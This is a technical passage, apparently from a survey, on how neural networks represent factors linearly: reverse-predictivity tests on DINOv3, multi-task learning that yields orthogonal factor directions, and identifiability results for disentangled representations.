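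d ≥ kK²B²/(εδ).

With two factors and K = B = 1, for example, 4,000 random features guarantee an error of at most 0.01 with 95% probability. The argument does not assume that the network has been trained. B grows as the factor becomes a less smooth function of the input, so a factor that depends on the pixels in a complicated way may require a width far greater than that of any real network. How much of the effect appears at ordinary widths is therefore an empirical question.

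A linear probe can decode factors perfectly even when they account for little of a representation's variance. Suppose the activation vector consists of k uncorrelated factors, each with variance 1, followed by M other coordinates, each with variance s² and uncorrelated with the factors. A probe that reads the first k coordinates makes no error. The factors account for k/(k + s²M) of the variance, which is 2% for two factors and 98 other coordinates of equal variance. Those other coordinates may well be nonlinear functions of the same factors.

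### The linear world model

Kutluozen and colleagues give the flat alternative an exact definition. A network f implements a linear world model of a set of factors if

f(x) = W z̃(x) + μ + ε(x), with E‖ε‖² ≤ σ²‖W‖²,

where z̃ contains the factors after centring and whitening, μ is a constant vector, and the remainder ε is uncorrelated with z̃. ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared entries of W and equals the variance that the factors contribute. The number σ² is thus an upper limit on the ratio of leftover variance to factor variance. At σ² = 0.1, the factors account for at least 1/1.1, or 91%, of the total.

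The columns of W can be at any angle to each other, so a linear world model need not be linearly disentangled. The parallelogram, whose shape and colour directions are 45° apart, is a linear world model with σ² = 0. For the tetrahedron, σ² is at least 0.5, because the interaction has half as much variance as the two factors together.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) defines linear representation much more permissively. A network represents a feature linearly at a given layer and on a given dataset if some linear probe keeps the average error below a chosen tolerance. Under that definition, a wide enough random network represents every smooth factor linearly. The survey treats the claim that the network uses the feature as separate, and the linear world model's condition on variance does not settle that claim either.

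### Three tests

#### Reverse predictivity

Like additive R², the first test predicts the activations from the factors. Its score is

R²_rev = 1 − E‖f − W_rev z − μ‖² / E‖f − E f‖²,

where W_rev and μ give the best linear prediction. Unlike additive R², it treats each factor as a number instead of fitting a separate vector to every value. For two-valued factors the scores coincide, so the tetrahedron again gets 2/3.

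The method comes from neuroscience. *Reverse Predictivity* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025) compared vision networks with neurons in the macaque inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects. Good models explained about 50% of the variance in the neurons' responses, yet often contained units that the neurons' responses could not predict. Predicting one monkey's neurons from another's worked equally well in both directions, so noisy recordings alone do not explain the asymmetry.

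A low reverse R² can have an innocent cause. Twelve numbers can only produce predictions in a twelve-dimensional subspace, and a representation may spread its variance over hundreds of dimensions. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore derive a ceiling. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances along the principal components of f, and let r be the number of linearly independent factors. No r-dimensional subspace contains more variance than the first r components, so

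R²_rev ≤ C_r = (λ₁ + … + λ_r) / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_d).

The ratio R²_rev/C_r is the share of the attainable variance that the factors take.

#### Spectral concentration

The second test locates the factors within the spectrum. One takes the first r principal components, computes for each the fraction of its variance that is linear in the factors, and averages these fractions:

SC = (1/r) Σ_{i≤r} R²(p_i | z),

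where p_i is the activation along component i. A strict linear world model scores close to 1, even if its factors differ greatly in variance.

In the twisted square (s, c, k·sc), both factors are perfectly decodable for every k. At k = 2, the interaction has variance 4 and each factor has variance 1. Reverse R² is 2/6 = 0.33 and its ceiling is 5/6 = 0.83, a ratio of 0.4. The first component is pure interaction and the second is linear in the factors, so SC is 0.5. At k = 0.5, reverse R² and its ceiling are both 0.89, so the ratio is 1, and SC is also 1. The ratio and SC therefore miss an interaction that is weaker than the factors, and detecting one requires checking reverse R² itself.

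#### Transfer

The third test resembles cross-condition generalization, with two drawing styles as the conditions. Kutluozen and colleagues subtract each style's mean activation, train a probe on one style, and correlate its predictions on the other style with the true factor values. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a paper on robot-control models, makes a similar distinction between "weak decodability", which is measured on new data from the training distribution, and "strong decodability", which is measured on inputs whose underlying factors have been changed.

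High scores on all three tests are necessary for a linear world model of the chosen factors, but not sufficient.

### A simulation with known factors

Kutluozen and colleagues first tried the tests on a case where they knew the answer. They drew two factors uniformly from a square, passed them through 256 fixed random cosine functions, and fed the result to a small network. They left some networks at their random weights and trained others, together with a linear readout, to output the two factors. They did this training with or without weight decay, which shrinks the weights at every training step.

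Random networks reached a forward R² (the ordinary probe score) of about 1 at a width of roughly 100. At width 1,024, forward R² no longer distinguished any of the networks:

| Network, width 1,024 | Forward R² | Reverse R² |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with weight decay | 1.000 | 0.9935 |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.000 | 0.7841 |
| Random | about 1 | about 0.2 |

In the network trained with weight decay, the first two principal components explained 99.57% of the variance, compared with about 25% in the random network. The trained activations lay on a plane and the random ones on a saddle when plotted along the two decoded factors and the largest remaining direction. The trained network was still far from linear, since it used almost 2,000 different linear pieces across the test inputs.

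Kutluozen and colleagues explain the effect of weight decay by the size of the readout weights. If a factor with standard deviation 1 moves the activations by only 0.1 along its direction, the readout needs a weight of 10 to recover it. If it moves them by 1, a weight of 1 is enough. Both solutions have the same error, so without a penalty on the weights they also have the same loss. Penalising large readout weights raises the loss of the fainter encoding, which pushes the factors into the directions with the most variance.

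This hypothesis is plausible, but the experiment does not test it in isolation. Weight decay acted on every weight in the network, including weights in earlier layers that produced variation the readout never used. Shrinking those weights would also raise reverse R². Applying weight decay only to the readout could separate the two effects.

In the simulation, reverse R² distinguished trained from random networks at every width. Spectral concentration and transfer (here from the centre of the square to its edges) did so less clearly as the networks grew wider. Spectral concentration stayed close to 1 for trained networks, but for random ones it rose from 0.16 at width 4 to 0.71 at width 1,024.

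### DINOv3 on SVG-World

To test real vision models, Kutluozen and colleagues built SVG-World, a set of drawn scenes, each with four people and two animals. Each scene comes in two styles, underwater (AquaWorld) and Western (WestWorld), with 10,000 images per style. The factors are the twelve position coordinates of the six figures. The main model is the base version of DINOv3, a vision transformer from Meta trained on unlabelled images, which represents each image as 768 numbers.

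A linear probe on DINOv3's features recovered the positions with an average forward R² of 0.88, compared with 0.33 for the same architecture with random weights. Part of that gap arose because the probe used a fixed penalty on its weights, which lowers the score of random features more because they have far less variance. With a penalty chosen by cross-validation, R² rose to 0.66 for the random network and 0.91 for DINOv3. At this width, a linear probe can decode much of the information from random features but not all of it, and it does worst on the small animals.

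Reverse R² was 0.18 for DINOv3 and 0.02 for the random network. In AquaWorld, DINOv3 reached 35% of its ceiling and the random network 5%. Capturing 90% of the variance predictable from the factors took 17 principal components for DINOv3 and 55 to 59 for random networks. The positions thus lie in leading directions of the trained representation, but those directions also contain much other information.

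Probes also partly transferred between the styles. On activations averaged over image patches, the correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 within a style to 0.65 across styles for DINOv3, and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the random network. Kutluozen and colleagues consider this the strongest sign of learned structure, because the gap between DINOv3 and the random network remained when the style changed. The pattern does not hold for every model. For CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions, the cross-style correlation was 0.34 with trained weights and 0.31 with random ones. For ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, it was 0.27 with trained weights and 0.46 with random ones.

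Probes decoded the positions better from larger DINOv3 models, but the positions accounted for a smaller share of the variance in those models. The table averages the results for both styles and uses the cross-validated penalty. Each cell lists the trained model's result first and the random model's second.

| Model | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Share of ceiling | Spectral concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
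| DINOv3 small | 0.86 / 0.45 | 0.257 / 0.023 | 0.38 / 0.04 | 0.27 / 0.03 |
| DINOv3 base | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.188 / 0.023 | 0.31 / 0.04 | 0.26 / 0.03 |
| DINOv3 large | 0.91 / 0.74 | 0.169 / 0.024 | 0.26 / 0.05 | 0.24 / 0.02 |

A larger general-purpose model presumably represents more properties of the scene, so any twelve of them account for less of the variance. Better decoding of the factors evidently does not mean that they account for more of the variance.

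The values were similar for real photographs. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits labeled with 40 yes-or-no attributes, DINOv3 and CLIP reached 28 to 36% of their ceilings, compared with 7 to 11% for networks with random weights.

### Where random networks score higher

On standard disentanglement datasets, the network with the higher forward R² can have the lower reverse R². On dSprites, DINOv3 had a forward R² of 0.42, against 0.16 for a network with random weights, but a reverse R² of only 0.09 against 0.61. Dividing each reverse R² by its ceiling still left DINOv3 behind, with 0.11 against 0.74. On MPI3D, which shows a robot arm holding an object, DINOv3 again had the higher forward R² (0.85 against 0.61) and the lower reverse R² (0.19 against 0.40). But the ceiling was 0.35 for DINOv3 and 0.96 for the random network, so DINOv3 scored higher as a share of the ceiling, with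 0.53 against 0.42.

The images largely explain this result. When one object moves in front of a plain background, its position, size and colour determine much of the variation in the pixels. A random network whose output stays close to its input preserves this structure without any training. On 3D Shapes, a dataset of simple coloured solids in a room, the raw pixels had a reverse R² of 0.84.

On SVG-World, pixels reduced to 32 × 32 had a forward R² of 0.995, a reverse R² of 0.17 and a 42% share of the ceiling. The base DINOv3 model scored 0.91, 0.19 and 31%. Its advantage over random weights is large, but on these scores it has no clear advantage over the reduced pixels.

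Reverse R² also depends on how the factors are coded as numbers. Suppose a representation places an angle θ on a circle, as (cos θ, sin θ). If the factor enters the regression as a sine and a cosine, reverse R² is 1. If it enters as the plain number θ, between −180° and 180°, reverse R² is 0.30, although the activations are the same. On 3D Shapes, switching from the first kind of coding to plain numbers for every factor changed DINOv3's reverse R² from 0.56 below that of the random networks to 0.08 above it. The difference from the random networks changed sign in this way for two of the six combinations of transformer and benchmark.

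### What a low score leaves open

Kutluozen and colleagues limit their conclusion to the factors they specified. A low score rules out a linear world model of those factors, but not other kinds of structure. Reverse predictivity and spectral concentration are linear and weighted by variance, so a factor scores too low if it appears in few inputs, changes the activations only slightly, or shares its direction with other features. A factor that the network encodes faithfully along a curve also scores low. Transfer tests can be better at detecting faint directions. Linear probes can also miss factors, because superposition can make them fail even when the representation is linear in its factors.

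Kutluozen and colleagues do not expect pretrained models to satisfy the strict definition. DINOv3's training objective does not push its representations towards factors that a researcher chooses later, and a model that serves many tasks would benefit from representing more than twelve positions. They treat the linear world model as one end of a scale and recommend publishing the reverse and transfer scores alongside probe accuracy. They also predict, but have not yet tested, that directions from low-scoring representations will work for steering a model on familiar inputs but work less well on new combinations of factors.

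## How learning many tasks at once produces orthogonal factor directions

In the simulation by Kutluozen and colleagues, a network trained to output the exact values of two factors came to represent them almost linearly. Much less informative targets can have a similar effect if there are enough of them. A yes-or-no task, such as deciding whether a fruit is ripe enough to eat, divides the space of factor values with a boundary, and the correct answer depends only on which side the fruit is on. A network trained on one such task can discard everything except the side. If one hidden layer serves many tasks whose boundaries run at different angles, it has to represent where each input lies relative to all of them. Enough boundaries determine the input's position, so the layer must carry the values of all the factors.

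### From probabilities to positions

Vafidis and colleagues prove a version of this claim for networks that gather evidence over time. Let x be a vector of D factor values. The network receives t observations of x. Each has independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ on every factor, and then passes through a fixed one-to-one function that may be highly nonlinear. Task i asks whether c_i·x > b_i, where c_i is a vector of length 1 perpendicular to the boundary. The N vectors c_i are the rows of a matrix C. The theorem has four conditions:

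- The network classifies optimally, which means that each output is the exact probability of "yes" given the observations.
- There is some noise (σ > 0).
- There are at least as many tasks as factors.
- The vectors c_i span the factor space, so every combination of factors matters to some task.

Under these conditions, the outputs determine μ, the average of the noisy factor values, which is the best estimate of x. Given the observations, x is normally distributed around μ with standard deviation σ/√t in every direction. If μ lies at the signed distance k_i = c_i·μ − b_i from a boundary, the probability of "yes" is

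Ŷ_i = Φ(k_i√t/σ),

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. Because Φ is strictly increasing, each probability corresponds to exactly one distance. The distances satisfy Cμ = k + b, and the solution is

μ = (CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ(k + b).

With two factors, this is like locating a point in a room from its distances to two walls that are not parallel. The nonlinear function makes no difference because it is one-to-one, so it loses no information.

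The linearity comes from the output units. The networks compute each probability by passing a weighted sum Z_i of hidden activations through a sigmoid. This S-shaped curve is almost identical to Φ once its input is multiplied by 0.59, so the two nearly cancel:

Z ≈ (√t/(0.59σ))(Cμ − b).

The vector Z is therefore approximately additive in the estimated factors. A linear probe can also recover μ from the last hidden layer, because Z is a linear function of that layer. But the hidden layer need not be additive, since it may contain other activity that the output weights cancel.

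### Why the directions become orthogonal

When factor j increases, Z moves along column j of C. The dot products between columns are the entries of CᵀC, so the factor directions are orthogonal exactly when this matrix is diagonal. It is a sum with one term per task:

CᵀC = c₁c₁ᵀ + c₂c₂ᵀ + … + c_Nc_Nᵀ.

If the boundaries have random orientations, the square of each component of c_i averages 1/D, and the product of two different components averages 0. The sum therefore approaches N/D times the identity matrix as N grows. The remaining cosine between two factor directions is typically about √(D/((D + 2)N)). For two factors, the cosine is 0.29 with six tasks and 0.14 with 24, so the directions are about 17° and 8° from a right angle.

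Orthogonality in Z reflects a balance among the tasks, so the orientation of the boundaries matters as well as their number. Two perpendicular boundaries, one for each factor, are enough to make CᵀC the identity. But if both factors count towards "yes" in every task, and the vectors c_i are spread evenly between the two axes, the average product of the two components is 1/π instead of 0. The angle between the factor directions then settles at about 50°, however many tasks there are.

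### Why noise helps

Without noise, an optimal classifier outputs exactly 0 or 1. Two inputs on the same side of every boundary get identical outputs, so a network can be optimal without distinguishing them. With noise, the optimal output is a probability that depends on the estimate's distance from the boundary. With σ = 0.2 and one observation, an estimate 0.1 from the boundary gives a probability of 0.69, and one 0.3 away gives 0.93. After 20 observations, the first probability is 0.99 and the second is almost 1, so the difference becomes hard for a network to learn.

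This calculation fits an experiment in which Vafidis and colleagues increased the noise during training and tested all networks at σ = 0.2. Networks trained with more noise classified less accurately during training, but their factors were easier to decode in regions that the decoder had not seen. Training on 3 tasks with more noise worked as well as training on 12 tasks with less noise.

### Experiments with trained networks

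In their main experiments, Vafidis and colleagues used recurrent networks with 64 neurons, two factors and 20 noisy observations per trial. After training the networks, they fitted a linear decoder on three quadrants of the factor space and tested it on the fourth. The median R² across five networks was 0.96 in the unseen quadrant and 0.97 in the other three. Both scores were close to the maximum, since the noise limits even a perfect estimate to 0.976.

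Accuracy in the unseen quadrant rose with the number of tasks. With more than two factors, it was poor when there were fewer tasks than factors and improved once there were at least as many tasks as factors. Correlation between the factors did little harm up to 0.97, but performance dropped sharply when the correlation was perfect.

LSTMs, recurrent networks with gated memory, decoded the factors best. Transformers built like GPT-2 did well even with only as many tasks as factors, and their decoder directions were already close to perpendicular. In the standard recurrent networks, the angles approached 90° only when the tasks far outnumbered the factors. Unlike GPT-2, the transformers had only one layer and 64 activations per position, and they were trained to classify streams of numbers.

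Johnston and Fusi had earlier found a similar effect in feedforward networks with five factors, without the noise that the theorem requires. The input was a deliberately tangled code in which about 4% of the units responded to any given stimulus. A network trained on one task collapsed its representation onto a line. With eight tasks, a classifier trained on one half of the factor space exceeded 90% accuracy on the other half. With nine, R² for the factor values exceeded 0.8. One plausible reason the effect can occur without noise is that many task boundaries cut the factor space into small cells, so knowing which cell a stimulus is in gives its position fairly well.

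Johnston and Fusi explain the shared geometry through the dimension of the training signal. The correct answers to P tasks form a vector of P numbers, but when each task divides the space of D factors with a straight boundary, most of the variation in these vectors lies in about min(P, D) dimensions. Gradient descent strengthens the part of the hidden activity that has this low dimension. Training replaced the tangled code even though a linear readout of the input could already perform the tasks.

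Learning the tasks separately can remove the effect. Vafidis and colleagues trained another recurrent network with one output and an extra input indicating which of two tasks to perform. It developed a separate line of stable states for each task, and the two factors could no longer be decoded. In a variant by Johnston and Fusi, each training example had the label for only one task, but this only raised the number of tasks needed to between 11 and 14. Labels for different tasks evidently do not have to arrive together. The network more likely needs to keep computing all the answers from the same activity, although two tasks are a small basis for this comparison.

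### Weight penalties and the cheapest solution

The theorem about optimal classifiers does not determine the geometry of the hidden layer. Wang and colleagues do so for a network with one hidden layer, trained to minimise

‖Y − W₂φ(WX)‖² + λ₁‖W‖² + λ₂‖W₂‖².

The columns of X are the inputs, with a constant 1 appended so that W includes the biases. Y contains the target labels, each +1 or −1, and φ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. All combinations of labels are equally frequent, and the penalties λ₁ and λ₂ are small. In the simplest case the inputs are whitened, which here means that each input has length 1 and different inputs are perpendicular. If the hidden layer has at least two neurons per label, every global minimum has a parallelism score of 1.

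Two labels are few enough to do the calculation by hand. Suppose each of the four coloured shapes activates its own input unit. Four hidden neurons can then respond as follows:

| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red triangle | a | 0 | a | 0 |
| Blue triangle | a | 0 | 0 | a |
| Red circle | 0 | a | a | 0 |
| Blue circle | 0 | a | 0 | a |

The step from circle to triangle is (a, −a, 0, 0) for both colours, and the step from blue to red is (0, 0, a, −a) for both shapes. The representation is additive and the two directions are perpendicular, so it is linearly disentangled.

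In this arrangement, if neuron 1 has bias β, its input weights must be a − β for each triangle and −β for each circle. The sum of squares, including the bias, is 2(a − β)² + 3β², which is smallest at β = 0.4a, where it equals 1.2a². The total for all four neurons is 4.8a². The shape output is the first activation minus the second, divided by a, and the colour output uses the other two neurons in the same way, so the four output weights have size 1/a and their squares sum to 4/a². When λ₁ = λ₂ = λ, the total penalty is smallest at a ≈ 0.96, where it is about 8.8λ.

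The tetrahedron, with one neuron per input, also classifies every input correctly. A neuron that responds to only one input has a penalty of 0.8a², so four have a penalty of 3.2a². But each output must combine all four neurons, which requires eight output weights and adds a penalty of 8/a². The smallest total is 10.1λ. The first arrangement therefore has a lower loss. Without biases, both arrangements would have a penalty of 11.3λ. They differ because a bias reduces the penalty most when a neuron responds to several inputs.

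The proof by Wang and colleagues also covers all other arrangements. They rewrite the loss as a function of how the neurons' input patterns are distributed. The resulting problem is convex, so any solution to its optimality conditions is a global minimum. All solutions have the same dot products between the hidden vectors, which determines the square up to rotation. The result extends to wide networks with several other activation functions, including tanh, although the function affects what individual neurons respond to.

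The optimal hidden layer maps all inputs with the same labels to a single point. It represents the labelled factors along orthogonal directions but discards anything that distinguishes inputs with the same labels. In Bengio and colleagues' terms, the representation disentangles the labelled factors and is invariant to everything else.

### When the input has other structure

The result also holds for inputs that are more closely aligned with the labels than whitened inputs are. It can fail when the input's structure unrelated to the labels is stronger than the structure that matches them. For the four coloured shapes, the only unrelated structure is the interaction, which separates the red triangle and blue circle from the other two. The proof requires the interaction to be no stronger in the input than shape or colour, where strength means squared size. If the interaction is more than five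 times as strong and the rest of the input stays the same, the penalty for one neuron per input falls below the penalty for the square.

Yang and colleagues derive the same condition from equations for how very wide ReLU networks learn. With clean labels and equally strong shape and colour, the activations before the ReLU end training with a parallelism of 1 exactly when the input's interaction is no stronger than its shape component. As the interaction grows without limit, parallelism approaches −1, where the change from circle to triangle points in opposite directions for red and blue. A linear network would still reach 1 with the same labels.

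### The best code for learning further tasks

Orthogonal directions also help a simple learner with tasks that were not part of training. Wakhloo, Slatton and Chung (2024), in *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure*, consider new yes-or-no tasks on the same factors, with p labelled examples of each. The learner's readout direction is essentially the average activation for "yes" minus the average for "no". The error rate, averaged over tasks, is

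E = (1/π) arctan √(π/(2pc²R) + 1/f + 1/s − 1).

Here c measures the overall correlation between activations and factors, and R is the effective number of dimensions that the activations occupy. The term f is highest when the factor directions are orthogonal and equally strong, and s is high when little noise lies along them. As p grows, the first term vanishes, so more examples cannot compensate for factor directions that are not orthogonal. A noiseless code made of many separate copies of the parallelogram has f = 9/14, and its error stays at 20% even with unlimited examples. For copies of the square, f = 1 and the error falls to zero.

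The optimal code for this learner gives the factors orthogonal directions. When there are few examples, it also gives little variance to the factors that affect the answers least, and this variance grows as the number of examples increases. The proof assumes Gaussian factors and activations, and large numbers of neurons, factors and examples. The argument for orthogonality also depends on the crude readout, since a linear regression would read the factors from the parallelogram without error.

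Wakhloo and colleagues tested the formula on recordings from the visual areas V4 and IT of two macaques, which viewed objects that varied in six factors, including size, position and angle. The formula accurately predicted readout errors, which were lowest in IT, the later area. But f was higher in the raw pixels than in either area, so more orthogonal factors cannot explain why IT did better than the pixels. The clearest gain in IT was in s, which means the better readout there came partly from moving irrelevant variation away from the factor directions.

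### Recordings from hippocampus and prefrontal cortex

The recordings that motivated the theories of multi-task learning came from animals with far fewer tasks. Marcus Benna reported in an abstract for the *28th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2019) that monkey neurons in the hippocampus and two frontal areas encoded several variables at once in a format that allows generalization. The full study, by Bernardi and colleagues, had eight kinds of trial, the most that three binary labels can distinguish. Wang and colleagues consider their own setting close to that study and to Courellis and colleagues' (2024) recordings from the human hippocampus during inference.

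Generalization for context was weaker when the monkeys made mistakes, which links the geometry to performance. But the experiment did not vary the number of tasks, so it cannot show that this number caused the geometry. Johnston and Fusi note that almost no experiments have studied animals that perform more than a couple of distinct tasks. Vafidis and colleagues reply that an animal need not perform its tasks simultaneously. They suggest that the circuits for earlier tasks keep computing the answers and so still shape the shared representation. A direct test would be to train animals on different numbers of tasks that use the same factors.

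### From small tasks to large models

The theories describe networks at an optimum, which large models may not reach. Even for small networks with several hidden layers, Wang and colleagues prove only that the orthogonal arrangement is a strict local minimum. Yang and colleagues therefore follow parallelism during training. In a linear network with one hidden layer, the final cosine between the shape directions for the two colours is

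α = (1 − √(ν_xν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_xν_y)),

where ν_x is the strength of the interaction relative to shape in the inputs, and ν_y is the same ratio in the targets. Clean labels for each factor have ν_y = 0, so α = 1. If both ratios are 0.25, α is only 0.6. In next-token prediction, ν_y may not be negligible, because each target word is a sample from a distribution.

More training can reduce parallelism. When the product ν_xν_y is below 1, α overshoots its final value, and with small initial weights it can stay near 1 for a long time before falling. Measured parallelism then depends on when training stopped. In a convolutional network that Yang and colleagues trained on 3D Shapes, parallelism did not improve steadily and levelled off well below 1.

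Large pretrained models also lack perfect parallelism. In Gemma 4 E2B, an open language model, Yang and colleagues measured 18 translation directions, such as English to Spanish, using 80 word pairs for each. Replacing the nonlinearity in the last feedforward block with the identity made the directions more parallel in all 18 cases and raised probe accuracy on held-out conditions by about one percentage point on average. The increase in parallelism agrees with their proof that, in very wide networks, ReLU and similar functions cannot increase positive parallelism and usually reduce it.

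The other large assumption is that the labels are the factors or simple functions of them. Johnston and Fusi tested this with tasks that divide the factor space into a grid and randomly assign each cell to "yes" or "no". Networks trained on 15 such tasks did not recover the factors. But when they combined 15 tasks with straight boundaries with more than 45 grid tasks, the representation remained strongly abstract. The tasks with straight boundaries have correlated answers and can share a few directions, whereas each grid task requires its own addition to the representation. A minority of suitable tasks may therefore be enough to make the representation abstract.

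Vafidis and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that language models fit their theory because next-word prediction rewards accurate probabilities and many predictions depend on the same underlying meaning. Their proof would apply only if the boundaries between likely and unlikely words were roughly straight in the factors of interest, and making many predictions doesn't ensure that.

In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, a controlled study, Park (2026) trained sequence models on seven geometric tasks about 5,075 cities. Models trained on different single tasks developed different geometries, while models trained on several tasks developed similar ones, even when they had no tasks in common. However, some tasks made it harder to integrate new cities by fine-tuning, including in models already trained on many tasks. Similar geometry across models does not show that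 factor directions are orthogonal, because two models can share the same non-orthogonal or curved arrangement.

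## Which factors a training objective can and cannot determine

In statistics, identifiability is the question of whether models that fit the same data equally well must represent the same factors. A factor is identifiable if every model that perfectly fits the data recovers it. Factors are identifiable up to a linear map if these models can differ only by an unknown linear mixing of the factors. With unlabelled data alone, factors are not identifiable even in the simplest case.

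### Rotating two Gaussian factors

Suppose the size z₁ and brightness z₂ of an object vary independently across a set of images, each following a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A function g turns each pair into an image. Now rotate every point (z₁, z₂) by 45°:

ẑ₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and ẑ₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2.

The joint density of size and brightness, exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2)/2π, depends only on the distance from the origin. Rotation preserves that distance, so the rotated coordinates ẑ₁ and ẑ₂ are also independent and normal with variance 1. A second function that takes ẑ₁ and ẑ₂, undoes the rotation and then applies g produces the same images with the same frequencies. It is therefore impossible to tell from any number of unlabelled images whether they were generated from size and brightness or from two mixtures of them.

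This rotation changes only the axes. As with the rotated square, the representation is still additive and its factor directions are still perpendicular. Other transformations preserve the density but not additivity, such as rotating each point by an angle that grows with its distance from the origin. Unlabelled data therefore do not determine additivity either.

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that the problem also arises for non-Gaussian factors. For any two or more independent factors with a probability density, infinitely many invertible transformations leave the joint distribution unchanged and make every new coordinate depend on every factor. One such transformation converts each factor to its percentile, replaces the percentile with the matching value of a standard normal variable,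 rotates the resulting vector, and then reverses the first two steps. If both factors are uniform between 0 and 1, a 45° rotation leaves (0.5, 0.5) in place but sends (0.9, 0.5) to (0.82, 0.18), so changing only the first factor changes both coordinates.

The theorem concerns arbitrary data, so it does not rule out unsupervised disentanglement in practice. Real images may have structure that a suitable learning method can exploit. To do so, the method needs a built-in preference for some solutions over others, and this preference has to match how the data were generated.

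Locatello and colleagues tested whether the methods of the time had such preferences. They trained 12,600 networks, one for each combination of six variants of the variational autoencoder, seven datasets, six regularisation strengths and 50 random seeds. All had the same architecture and ten coordinates. On average, the method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest.

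Choosing good settings required labels. Settings selected with one seed did at least as well as a random choice in 80.7% of trials when the dataset and score stayed the same. This fell to 59.3% on a different dataset and to 54.9% when the score changed too. Measures that need no labels, such as reconstruction error, did not reliably predict which networks were better. Much later research has therefore looked for additional information that can determine the factors.

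### Adding a second observed variable

Independent component analysis (ICA) recovers independent sources from signals that mix them. It works for linear mixtures of non-Gaussian sources, but the sources of nonlinear mixtures are not identifiable in general. One remedy is to use an auxiliary variable, something observed alongside the input, such as the time of recording.

Suppose size has variance 4 in the first half of a video and 1 in the second, while brightness has variance 1 and then 4. The covariance of the rotated coordinates is half the variance of brightness minus half the variance of size, so it is −1.5 in the first half and +1.5 in the second. The rotated coordinates are dependent within each half, so a model that assumes independence within each half can rule them out.

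*Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul et al., 2024) summarises the general method, which trains a network to distinguish true pairs of input and auxiliary variable from mismatched ones. If the factors are independent given a sufficiently informative auxiliary variable, each coordinate of the optimal representation is an invertible function of one factor. In a more restricted case, the factors are recovered only up to a linear map. For example, if the factors are Gaussian, only their means change over time and all variances stay equal, then rotating the factors leaves them independent at every moment.

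### Classifiers that agree up to a linear map

Many networks compute the probability of a label y for an input x as

p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where f(x) is the representation in the last hidden layer, g(y) is a vector for the label, and the sum runs over all labels y′. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, showed that two such networks with identical probabilities have the same representation up to a linear map.

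The proof is short. For two labels a and b, the sum cancels from the ratio of their probabilities, and the logarithm of the ratio is (g(a) − g(b))·f(x). If a second network with functions f* and g* gives the same probabilities, then

(g(a) − g(b))·f(x) = (g*(a) − g*(b))·f*(x).

With M activations in the layer, M pairs of labels give M linear equations. If the differences between the paired label vectors are linearly independent in both networks, solving the equations gives f*(x) = A f(x), where A is an invertible matrix that does not depend on x. This independence requirement, called the "diversity condition", requires at least M + 1 labels.

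Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. After linear transformations chosen to maximize correlation, the models' last layers were more strongly correlated than any of the three earlier layers tested. This pattern fits the theorem, which covers only the last layer. But the theorem assumes representations of equal width, and the four models have different widths.

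Agreement between networks also does not show that either is linear in the true factors, because both could contain the same curved function of them. Reizinger and colleagues close this gap with an assumption about the data. Each input has a factor vector z of length 1, and each class c has a centre v_c, also of length 1. Within a class, the density of z is proportional to exp(κv_c·z), where κ controls how tightly the inputs cluster around the centre. A continuous one-to-one function then turns z into the input. If all classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

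log [p(a|x)/p(b|x)] = κ(v_a − v_b)·z.

An optimal classifier must reproduce these log-odds, and the log-odds it computes are linear in f(x). Therefore, f(x) is a linear function of z if there are enough classes in sufficiently varied directions. This holds even when the labels are not meaningful, such as when every training image has its own label, shared only with altered copies of that image.

The linearity comes from the assumption that the factors shift the log-odds of the classes linearly. If a researcher described the same inputs by the cube of each factor, the network would not be linear in those cubes. The theorem explains why classifiers represent some variables linearly, but those variables need not be the ones a person would name.

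Reizinger and colleagues checked the result on simulated data with 1,000 samples. The table gives the R² of a linear probe for the true factors.

| Simulation | R² |
|---|---|
| 5 factors, 100 classes, κ = 10 | 0.998 |
| 10 factors | 0.972 |
| 20 factors | 0.821 |
| 10 classes | 0.975 |
| Tighter clusters (κ = 50) | 0.655 |
| Normal distribution within classes | 0.996 |
| Laplace distribution within classes | 0.854 |

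The value for tight clusters may be low because the loss constrains log-odds only weakly when the labels are nearly certain. Probabilities of 0.99999 and 0.999999 correspond to log-odds of 11.5 and 13.8, but their losses differ by less than 0.00001. A network can therefore be almost optimal and still be far from a linear function of the factors.

The experiments on images are harder to interpret. Reizinger and colleagues trained a convolutional network only to name the shapes in dSprites, and a linear probe then predicted horizontal and vertical position with a correlation of 0.99. But dSprites combines every shape with every position, so a perfect shape classifier could discard position, and the theorem cannot explain why this network kept it. A linear probe on the raw pixels already reached 0.92, and they did not compare the trained network with one that had random weights.

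They probed two networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, for properties that human annotators had marked in real photographs. They could decode most of these properties better than chance, but some, such as whether an image was unusually dark or bright, could also be decoded from untrained networks or pixels.

### Tasks that depend on few factors

Ordinary training cannot remove the remaining linear mixing because the predictor's weights can compensate for it, so mixed and unmixed representations fit the data equally well. *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Deleu et al., 2022) resolves this ambiguity by limiting how many coordinates each predictor can use.

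Suppose some tasks depend only on size and others only on brightness. If the representation is axis-aligned, with size and brightness in separate coordinates, each task needs one nonzero weight. After a 45° rotation, each task needs two, so a limit of one nonzero weight per task excludes the rotated representation. In the general theorem, many tasks share a representation, and each predictor may use no more coordinates than the number of factors its task depends on. The optimal representation then recovers every factor in its own coordinate, up to order and scale.

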